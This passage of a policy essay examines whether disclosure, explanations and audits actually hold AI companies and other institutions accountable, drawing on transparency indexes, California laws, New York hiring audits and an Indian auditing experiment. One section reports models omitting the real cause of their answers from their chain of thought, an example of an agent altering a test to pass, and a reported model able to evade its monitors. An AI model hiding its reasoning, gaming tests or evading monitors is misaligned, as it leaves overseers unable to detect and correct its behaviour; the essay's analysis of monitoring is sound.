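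Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and social norms seem to reduce disclosure's harmful effects in some studies. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the point is reasonable. A doctor may sincerely believe in a drug she is paid to promote, and then neither she nor her patient can tell how far off her judgement is.

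When an AI company admits in a report that its tests are immature, or that it profits from the model it is assessing, readers may likewise find this disarming and trust the rest of the report more. This is only an analogy, because the experiments tested individual advisers, whereas many people write and check a company's report. The finding doesn't justify hiding a conflict of interest, but it is a reason to remove the conflict where possible, for example by having another organisation run the tests, rather than treat disclosure as a solution.

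### Disclosure in place of control

Even a reader who understands everything in a report may be unable to act on it. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system does not mean understanding it or having power over it. A warehouse worker might learn exactly how an algorithm sets his shifts and still have to work them. Ananny and Crawford suggest looking beyond the code to the people and institutions around it, since those are what would have to change.

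The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute (2021) accuses technology companies of "transparency-washing", or using disclosure to draw attention away from larger questions about their power and conduct. For example, a social media company might respond to complaints that it controls too much of public debate by publishing detailed figures on the posts it removes. Its critics might then spend years arguing about the quality of the figures while the company remains just as powerful.

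Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a review of technologies for making computer systems more transparent, describes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's argument that disclosure can add to regulation but can't replace it. Hicks makes a similar point about proposals to label datasets with their flaws, much as food is labeled with its ingredients. A label doesn't stop anyone from training a bad model on the data, and a company that can influence what goes on the label may even use it as cover.

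In England, disclosure replaced a stronger check. The government stopped requiring formal audits of local authorities and instead required the authorities to publish datasets, with little explanation of what the figures meant. Laurence Ferry and Peter Eckersley found that this weakened accountability. Residents had more data than before, but they no longer had an auditor with the knowledge and time to find problems and tell them what was wrong.

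A charge of transparency-washing is much harder to prove when there was no audit to replace. If a company publishes a poor report and no legislator was considering anything stronger, the public has lost nothing and may have gained a little. The accuser has to show that the report helped to prevent a better measure. The same difficulty arises with technical safety work that companies offer in place of regulation.

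Ferry and Eckersley also found that disclosure can do the most good where official controls are worst. In countries without effective regulation, published information can help people get around corrupt official audits. The value of a disclosure therefore depends heavily on what it replaces.

### Disclosure that works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure policies in many fields and concluded that a policy works best when the information fits into decisions people already make. Restaurant hygiene grades are a standard example. In Los Angeles, an inspector sums up the state of a kitchen in a single letter, which the restaurant has to display where customers can see it as they decide whether to go in. An owner who expects a bad grade to drive customers away has a reason to clean the kitchen. However, researchers disagree about whether the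 grades reduced food poisoning, and a single letter leaves out most of what the inspector saw.

Complex disclosure can also work. Browsers use digital certificates to confirm that a website belongs to, for example, a particular bank. Organisations called certificate authorities issue them, and an authority that makes a mistake or is hacked might issue a certificate for the bank's website to a thief. Certificate Transparency, which Hicks uses as a case study, deals with this by putting certificates in public logs. The bank can use a program to check the logs for certificates in its name that it didn't request. Major browsers reject most certificates that aren't in a log, so an authority can't easily avoid disclosure.

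To stop its operator from quietly removing an entry, the log uses hashes, the short strings that Anthropic used to prove it had found software flaws. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. The operator signs this final hash, which would change if any entry changed. As the log grows, the operator can prove that the new version still contains everything in the old one. The proof stays short because doubling the size of the log lengthens it by only about one hash. An operator who shows different versions of the log to different people, or who promises to add a certificate and then doesn't, leaves evidence that others can use against him.

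These logs are far longer than any company's safety report, and hardly anyone reads them in full. The bank can still find the thief's certificate because its program checks every entry for the bank's name. The bank also has a strong reason to look, and browser makers can punish a misbehaving authority by rejecting its certificates. A reader of a company's safety report may have none of these advantages.

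AI companies could borrow part of the idea by entering each safety test in a public log before they knew the result, perhaps giving only a hash if the details were dangerous. If a company later published nine results from ten tests, outsiders would know to ask about the tenth, and the company's silence would be much easier to interpret. The log would prove that nobody had altered the record afterwards, but not that the tests were any good, and it wouldn't reveal a test that the company never entered.

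## What do AI companies' published safety documents reveal?

For now, outsiders mostly depend on documents that AI companies write about themselves, such as system cards, safety frameworks and summaries of training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked what these companies disclose since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators.

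Of these indicators, 34 concern how a company built its model, including the data and computing power it used. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Each adequate disclosure earns one point. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

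| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The questions changed in 2025, so that year's fall in scores doesn't mean that companies disclosed a third less. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were completely new, and many were stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and gives the same warning about the criteria.

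Comparing a company's answers to the same question from different years is more reliable. In 2024 OpenAI said Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a supplier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Mistral lost a point because its flagship model no longer had open weights, which is a change in its product as well as its disclosure.

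Scores also varied widely around the mean. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while the other ten companies averaged just under 30.

### What the frontier developers leave out

The table shows the share of points that five large developers earned on some of the main subjects, next to the average for all 13 companies.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
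| Size and make-up of training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing power and its environmental cost | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 11% | 26% |
| How much and for what people use the model | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Rules for users | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 69% |
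| **Total score out of 100** | 46 | 41 | 35 | 31 | 14 | 41 |

Companies disclose the most about what customers may do with their models and the least about what went into them. Publishing usage rules has few drawbacks for them and helps protect them in court. Anthropic and OpenAI are much more forthcoming about risks and safeguards than their total scores suggest, so their scores on those topics are more useful than the totals to a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic misuse.

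The missing figures on computing power still matter for safety because California's frontier AI law applies above a threshold of computing operations. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing their final training run used. For every other model in the index, the public would have to rely on estimates to judge whether the law applied.

IBM's high score shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but not that a frontier developer could do so as easily. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, far below the $100 million threshold in the vetoed California bill SB 1047. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

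Who the companies sell to may explain some of the difference in scores. The three top scorers sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about training data. It also has the bargaining power to get an answer. Someone who uses a free chatbot has neither. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39.

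Some facts are public but very hard to find. For six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues searched websites, technical papers and other documents themselves, and had an AI agent search separately. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Specialists who spent weeks looking for particular facts overlooked this many, so an ordinary customer has little chance of finding them. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people had to check everything it found.

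### What an outsider can check in a system card

The 2025 index judged OpenAI on o3, which the company has since replaced several times. OpenAI published the results of risk tests when it released o3, named outside parties it had hired to assess risks, and reported how well its safeguards worked. Only four of the 13 companies published risk test results at release, so OpenAI did better than most.

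Outsiders with an account could check some of what OpenAI published about o3. They could test whether the model refused dangerous requests, or run a public mathematics test and compare the score with OpenAI's. They had to take the results of the risk tests on trust, because OpenAI didn't publish the code and prompts needed to repeat them. OpenAI also didn't disclose the size of the model or of its training data, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the test questions were already in that data.

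None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much of the test material was also in their models' training data, which researchers call train-test overlap. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 60% of questions that are new to it. If 30 of the test questions were in its training data and it remembers all the answers, it scores 30 plus 60% of the other 70, or 72. A reader who sees only the 72 in the system card can't work out that the model would get 60% on new questions.

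Overlap between a model's training data and a test of weapons knowledge could make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the overlap is with a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, the model could look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse those exact requests and still comply with reworded ones.

Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released what outsiders would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for risk tests, and no company did for tests of safeguards. Companies have good reason to keep weapons-related tests secret, but not most tests of bias or ordinary mistakes, or how much the test and training data overlap.

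System cards can also become less detailed on a subject from one model to the next. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI said that it used human reviewers and automated systems to catch misuse, and that it warned, suspended or banned people who kept breaking the rules. Wan and colleagues found that the o3 card said little more on this subject than that the model can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may break OpenAI's policies. Readers of the o3 card couldn't tell whether OpenAI was still enforcing its rules as strictly.

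### How to score well without revealing much

The index's creators have been open about its weaknesses. In the first edition, Bommasani and colleagues warned that a developer could game the index by stating that it withholds some information and justifying the decision. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges that it set a low bar on many indicators and cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

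The 2025 edition has stricter criteria but kept a version of this rule. A company that rents its computing power can earn a point on energy use by saying it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. This is fair to the company and tells the public whom to ask, but the public still doesn't learn how much energy the model used.

Every indicator also counts equally. A company earns two points for publishing its terms of use and a list of changes to its model, which all 13 companies did. It earns one point for testing the model's risks before release and publishing the results.

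Scores also depend partly on effort. The seven companies that filled in their own reports scored about twice as high on average as the six whose reports the researchers compiled. Some of that gap comes from differences between the companies themselves. On six indicators based on facts anyone can look up, such as whether the weights are public, the volunteers averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is much smaller, so much of the rest probably comes from filling in the form. Companies raised their scores by almost ten points on average after they saw a first draft. The researchers also gave companies sample answers, and nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of those samples.

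Companies that submit reports to the index still inform the public, because the index publishes the reports. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Disclosing information to raise a score is good if the indicators cover useful things. Companies that don't participate are a bigger problem for the index. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies it contacted submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they avoided a low score because they weren't scored.

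The index also has possible conflicts of interest, which it discloses. One of its lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. A colleague reviewed his work, and according to the paper, the team had finalized the scores before he took the job. Another lead researcher helped write the European code of practice that some of the companies have signed.

### Open weights, closed records

A developer that releases its model's weights may still disclose little about how it made the model. Developers often call such models "open", which many readers take to mean that they can find out how the models were made. On the index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known developers of open-weight models in 2025, averaged about 30 points, while Writer, which kept its weights closed, scored 72. Of the five companies with open-weight flagship models, only IBM released code that lets others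 train the model as well as run it.

Meta let anyone download Llama 4 but published no technical report for it. Meta also gave no list of the kinds of content Llama 4 should avoid, though it had given one for an earlier model, Llama 2, that included help with crimes and unqualified medical advice.

The index probably underrates open weights as a check on safety claims, since it gives only one point for them. An independent biologist can test an open-weight model without permission, even if its system card is useless. But she can't learn from the weights whether the developer used people's medical records or underpaid the workers who labelled the data. The word "open" is therefore misleading mostly when a developer uses it to claim credit, or a legal exemption, for openness about things the weights don't reveal.

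### Why companies withhold information

Google gave the most specific reasons. It said that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by planting material that would corrupt the model, and that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, especially when combined with other facts about the model. It added that the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects and that a model's cost is confidential business information.

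Anthropic gave the same short answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. This may be true in every case, but a reader can't tell whether the company is withholding something valuable to competitors or just something awkward to disclose.

Companies also have legal reasons to withhold information, though they are less likely to mention these publicly. Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that listed the books in its training data might give other copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks can also invite lawsuits, while disclosing capabilities attracts customers. This would explain why companies disclose more about capabilities than risks, even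 if no one is being opaque for strategic reasons.

Security is sometimes a weaker reason for withholding information than it sounds. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models' weights from theft, and researchers found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. By the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies scored had described their protections, some in response to the index's questions. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they decline to answer other questions. A general description evidently doesn't help thieves much. The earlier finding was also embarrassing for companies that had made the promise, and researchers could reach it only because the promise was public.

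### What SB 53 makes companies publish

California's SB 53 legally requires some of this disclosure. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a working group to design a policy for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI (Lam Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025).

The law's heaviest duties fall on developers that exceed both 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. It covers catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarises as incidents that injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It does little for a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects.

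| What a large developer must produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A safety framework, reviewed every year | The public |
| A report on each new frontier model | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The same office |

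The summaries on internal use address the secrecy that worried Davidson and colleagues in their study of AI-enabled coups. Under SB 53, the state should learn about the catastrophic risks of a model that a company never releases, but the public may not, because the law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praises the updates, summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop", though much of this exchange is between the companies and one state office.

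A developer may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is much better than redacting without notice, because readers can see that something is missing and an investigator could later ask for it. But the developer initially decides what counts as a trade secret.

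California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns that about every 26 minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking its transparency rules, or up to $600 million for the same company. Paying $1 million wouldn't hurt a company of that size, but the penalty might still damage its reputation with customers or investors.

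SB 53 also punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the framework more force than a voluntary promise but also gives companies good reason to word it vaguely. Suppose one company promises to repeat its weapons tests every three months and another promises to repeat them "as appropriate". If both wait five months, only the first has clearly broken the law. Companies must still address every subject the law lists.

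*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after SB 53 passed, treats the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. The report defends the law as a way to gather evidence, since legislating too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed. The state therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and has officials check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

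So far there is more trust than verification. Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen the field of people and organisations that can evaluate models, and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Experts are so few that companies and regulators draw on the same people. Of those who contributed to the report or advised on it, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the state office that receives the companies' reports. The report lists these moves, and they don't make its advice wrong.

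Under the EU's AI Act, a company can avoid reporting an incident without necessarily breaking the law. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but whether an incident qualifies depends on how one reads the definition. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and hasn't disclosed whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. The institute thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. Both incidents became public anyway, but people can't ask why a company didn't report an incident they never hear about.

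### A training-data law that tells people little

Another California disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and approximate size, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they bought or licensed it.

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use AB 2013 to illustrate three ways a disclosure law can fail. They call it a specification gap when the law requires information that can't serve the law's purpose. An enforcement gap occurs when there is no reliable way to make companies disclose or to catch false statements. An impact gap occurs when the information is accurate but changes nothing. Several of the paper's authors have also worked on or advised the transparency index.

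Supporters of AB 2013 hoped it would reduce bias, protect privacy and copyright, and help consumers choose products. These goals require different information.

| What someone wants to know | What they would need | Does AB 2013 provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A statement from the developer | Yes |
| Does it include my novel? | A way to search the data for it | No |
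| Does it represent the population fairly? | A large random sample, or all of the data | No |
| Does it include the questions from this test? | A way to search the data for them | No |

Some of the gap arose while the bill was moving through the legislature. Opponents argued that it would expose trade secrets and that its terms were vague. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", let companies give ranges instead of exact numbers, and added exemptions. The trade secret objection was reasonable, but the compromise kept the bill's broad aims while removing much of the information that might have achieved them.

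Even full access to the training data wouldn't show whether a model is biased. A developer can train a fair model on unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight, or an unfair one on representative data. Testing the model would be a better way to check for bias.

AB 2013 doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcing it. The attorney general can probably sue under California's general unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money because the company failed to disclose something, which is much harder than showing that it copied their work.

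A company that obeys a disclosure law may also take on more risk than one that doesn't. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, which equals the maximum penalty for 600,000 disclosure violations. It is unclear how a court would count violations, but a company with something to hide could easily decide that not disclosing would cost less.

Checking whether a summary is true is harder still. A model can learn from a book without repeating it, so a novelist who can't get a chatbot to reproduce her sentences hasn't shown that the developer left her book out of the training data. If the chatbot does reproduce them, that doesn't prove the developer used her book, because a model can sometimes produce a passage word for word that it wasn't trained on.

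One promising method is to plant evidence. Suppose the novelist invents 1,000 odd sentences, picks one at random and hides it in the online edition of her book. Later she measures the probability the model assigns to each one. If the developer never used her book, the planted sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If it ranks first, she has strong evidence that the developer used the book. But she has to plant the sentence before the developer collects the data, and the developer might filter out strange sentences. She also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide.

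Shen and colleagues warn that people who propose "nutrition facts" for AI often assume the labels will be accurate without enforcement. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled foods at random and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Finding out what went into a model is much harder than measuring the vitamins in food.

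OpenAI posted a short document saying that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which is true of almost any large developer. Google posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's statement was the most detailed and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's privacy or copyright.

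Google acknowledges in its statement that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information, an admission that could be used against the company. It says it uses the copyrighted material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". An author can't tell from this whether Google trained on her work or, if it did, whether it would rely on a license or on the law to justify doing so.

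xAI sued to block the law instead. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that the state was compelling it to speak. It also said that the law never explains how the information would help consumers, so competitors would be the real beneficiaries. The complaint about consumers is a good one, and Shen and colleagues largely share it. The claim about competitors is harder to believe after reading what the other companies posted. A rival could learn very little from a statement that OpenAI uses public data.

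Better summaries might not change much either. A customer who objects to copyrighted training data may find no good chatbot made without it. Labeling rules can also have unintended effects. When US law began requiring labels for sesame, an allergen, some food makers added sesame to their products and listed it, because the law penalized them for failing to list it but not for using it. An AI company could likewise declare that its data "may include" every category of sensitive material, protecting itself without removing any of it.

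Shen and colleagues recommend that AI companies write their disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret the technical details for everyone else. They also recommend a standard form, which would make unanswered questions easy to spot. The EU already requires developers to fill in a common template on their training data, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that don't.

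## Can explanations and audits hide what they are meant to show?

A company can also meet a demand for openness by explaining its system or by hiring an auditor to examine it on the public's behalf. Either can be more useful than a long document that few people read. But the company usually writes the explanation and chooses the auditor, so it keeps much control over what outsiders learn.

### Explanation in place of disclosure

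Suppose a bank uses a secret machine learning model to decide on loans. Nobody can follow the model's millions of calculations, so the bank builds a simpler model that imitates the first and uses it to give each applicant a reason for the decision. Engineers developed such techniques, known as explainable AI, to find faults in their own models. The same techniques let a company offer reasons without disclosing its model or training data.

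The imitation can't be exact. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. Suppose the bank's simple model agrees with the real one on 95% of 10,000 applications. If 400 of the 500 disagreements are among the 1,000 applicants from one ethnic minority, the explanation is wrong for 40% of that group but only about 1% of everyone else.

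The bank can also choose among true explanations. Perhaps it would have approved a woman's loan if she had either earned $5,000 more or lived in a richer district. If the bank mentions only her income, its explanation is true, but she never learns that her address counted against her. Researchers have shown that a developer can also construct explanations that make a biased model look fair.

Some legal scholars worry that explanations make secrecy legitimate. People want to see inside a system because they need to know why it treated them as it did. Once a company gives them reasons, it can claim to have met that need and can keep the model secret for good. The European Central Bank used a similar argument when it was under pressure to be more open. It resisted releasing raw documents and said that transparency also meant structuring information so the public could understand it.

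The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can go wrong when outsiders can't examine a system. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, and some went bankrupt or lost their children to foster care. Victims who challenged the system were told that officials couldn't access the algorithm's inputs. Even if officials had offered explanations, the victims could not have checked them.

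The objection is much stronger when an explanation replaces disclosure than when it is offered alongside it. A rejected loan applicant can't do much with a model's parameters and may only want to know what to change before she applies again. A journalist or scientist with access to the model could check whether the bank's reasons are true.

Disclosure can also help people game a system. Rudin replies that gaming a well-designed system often means doing what its designers want. For example, someone who pays off debts to improve a credit score becomes a better borrower. That argument holds for credit scores but not for safeguards against making weapons, because anyone who games those safeguards gets help with a weapon.

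As it stood in 2023, the draft of the EU's AI Act let national authorities demand the source code and training data of a high-risk system if they needed them, but required them to keep what they learned confidential. This would let a qualified outsider check a company's account without exposing its secrets to competitors. However, the draft relied mainly on companies to monitor their own systems and report problems, so an authority might not know which systems to inspect.

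### When a clear model hides its mistakes

Even a complete and accurate explanation can make people worse at spotting errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the formula behind the predictions.

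The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the formula had the information to notice this, but in the first experiment they corrected the model's estimate less, on average, than people who saw only the black box. The second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels, had the same result.

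The simplest version of the model helped people predict its estimates. But they were no more likely to follow the model on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better by accepting its estimates.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The problem returned in the fourth experiment, where participants didn't write down estimates first, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the figures in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

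The participants were laypeople using one simple kind of model, so professionals might do better. Transparency also helped the researchers, who could design apartments that would fool the model because they could read its formula. This would have been harder with a black box. Transparency thus helped specialists who were looking for a flaw but hindered ordinary users, which suggests giving specialists full access and warning users when a case is unusual.

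### When a model writes out its reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like an ideal explanation because the model produces it while working on the problem, and people can read it. Developers also use it to catch misbehaviour. For example, if a coding agent writes that it will alter a test so its faulty program passes, a monitor can flag it.

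But the written reasoning can omit what led to the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. Models often switched to the suggested answer and gave reasons that didn't mention the hint. Those models are now old, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it happens today.

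The same year, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. In 2026, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

OpenAI said in its safety overview that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI had seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

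OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result. But a model that is harder to monitor can look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and its written reasoning reveals the misbehaviour in 60 of those 100, so the monitor raises 60 alarms. If the next model misbehaves just as often but its reasoning reveals it only 20 times, the developer may think misbehaviour has fallen by two thirds. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore more reassuring if its testers checked what Astra did and didn't rely on what it wrote.

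Astra's design may also influence other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a calculation through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work in numbers that people can't read, before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the prospect that other developers might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

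Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead efforts to create an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. But if looped models are cheaper to run, a company that ignored the standard would have an advantage over those that followed it.

### New York's missing audits

An independent auditor could check a system without relying on the company's explanations. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software of this kind. Employers that use certain programs to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the programs for racial and gender bias every year. They must also post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

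For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents that autumn, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some were very hard to find. Employers put them in page footers, in FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity statements.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used hiring software at all. The law also covers a program only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same program slightly differently, and only one of them may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it didn't apply to them.

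The study calls this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The figures are also limited because the law was only a few months old, most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The audits that employers did post were suspiciously favourable. US regulators and courts often check for discrimination using a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If a program selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the women's rate is 76% of the men's, which is below four fifths and so suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below four fifths. But auditors told researchers in interviews that many programs on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several also said that some of their clients had paid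 for an audit and then not posted it.

Employers have a good reason not to publish an audit. The New York law doesn't prohibit biased software, but a published audit can give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit under other laws. The maximum fine for not posting one is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

Selective publication can mislead the public even if every audit is accurate. Suppose 100 programs pass the four-fifths rule and 100 fail. If employers publish 30 of the passing audits and two of the failing ones, 94% of the published audits are passes, although half of the programs fail.

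An audit can also omit results. Employers left out 20% of the ratios because the groups made up less than 2% of the data. The city allows this because results for very small groups are unreliable. But most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups, who may have particular reason to worry about discrimination.

The auditors' methods are another weak point. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their software, so they and their auditors typically can't see its training data or inner workings.

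The city has done little to make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems handling complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Requiring every employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, and collecting the audits in one public register, would help.

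### What changed when plants couldn't choose their auditors

An auditor may also report falsely to please the client who pays. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits of their emissions to the state regulator since 1996. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

Auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but these safeguards didn't work. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Control plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped required measurements because they were paid so little. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable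 that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants for two years and left about half of them under the old rules. For the others, they

- assigned an auditor at random,
- paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool,
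- sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the readings, without telling the auditors which ones, and
- in the second year, paid more to auditors whose readings had matched the engineers' more closely.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal standard. Many reported figures just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have attracted attention. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

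Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The audit reports went to the plant and the regulator, whereas New York's audits were meant for job applicants, who could do little with them except apply elsewhere. An audit the public never sees can therefore do more good than a published one if it reaches someone who can punish violations.

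The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work, even with occasional checks.

AI audits would be harder to check this way. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar figures, but two teams that test the same model for weapons knowledge may get very different results because one is better at getting answers out of it. An auditor could honestly report that a model is harmless after testing it badly. A second team could still repeat a sample of the tests if the first had to save its methods and the exact version of the model.

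Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and there are few for AI. A developer could reasonably object to giving a stranger access to its most dangerous model. A regulator could address that objection by vetting a pool of auditors, then choosing among them at random. The random choice would also prevent officials from sending a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to another.

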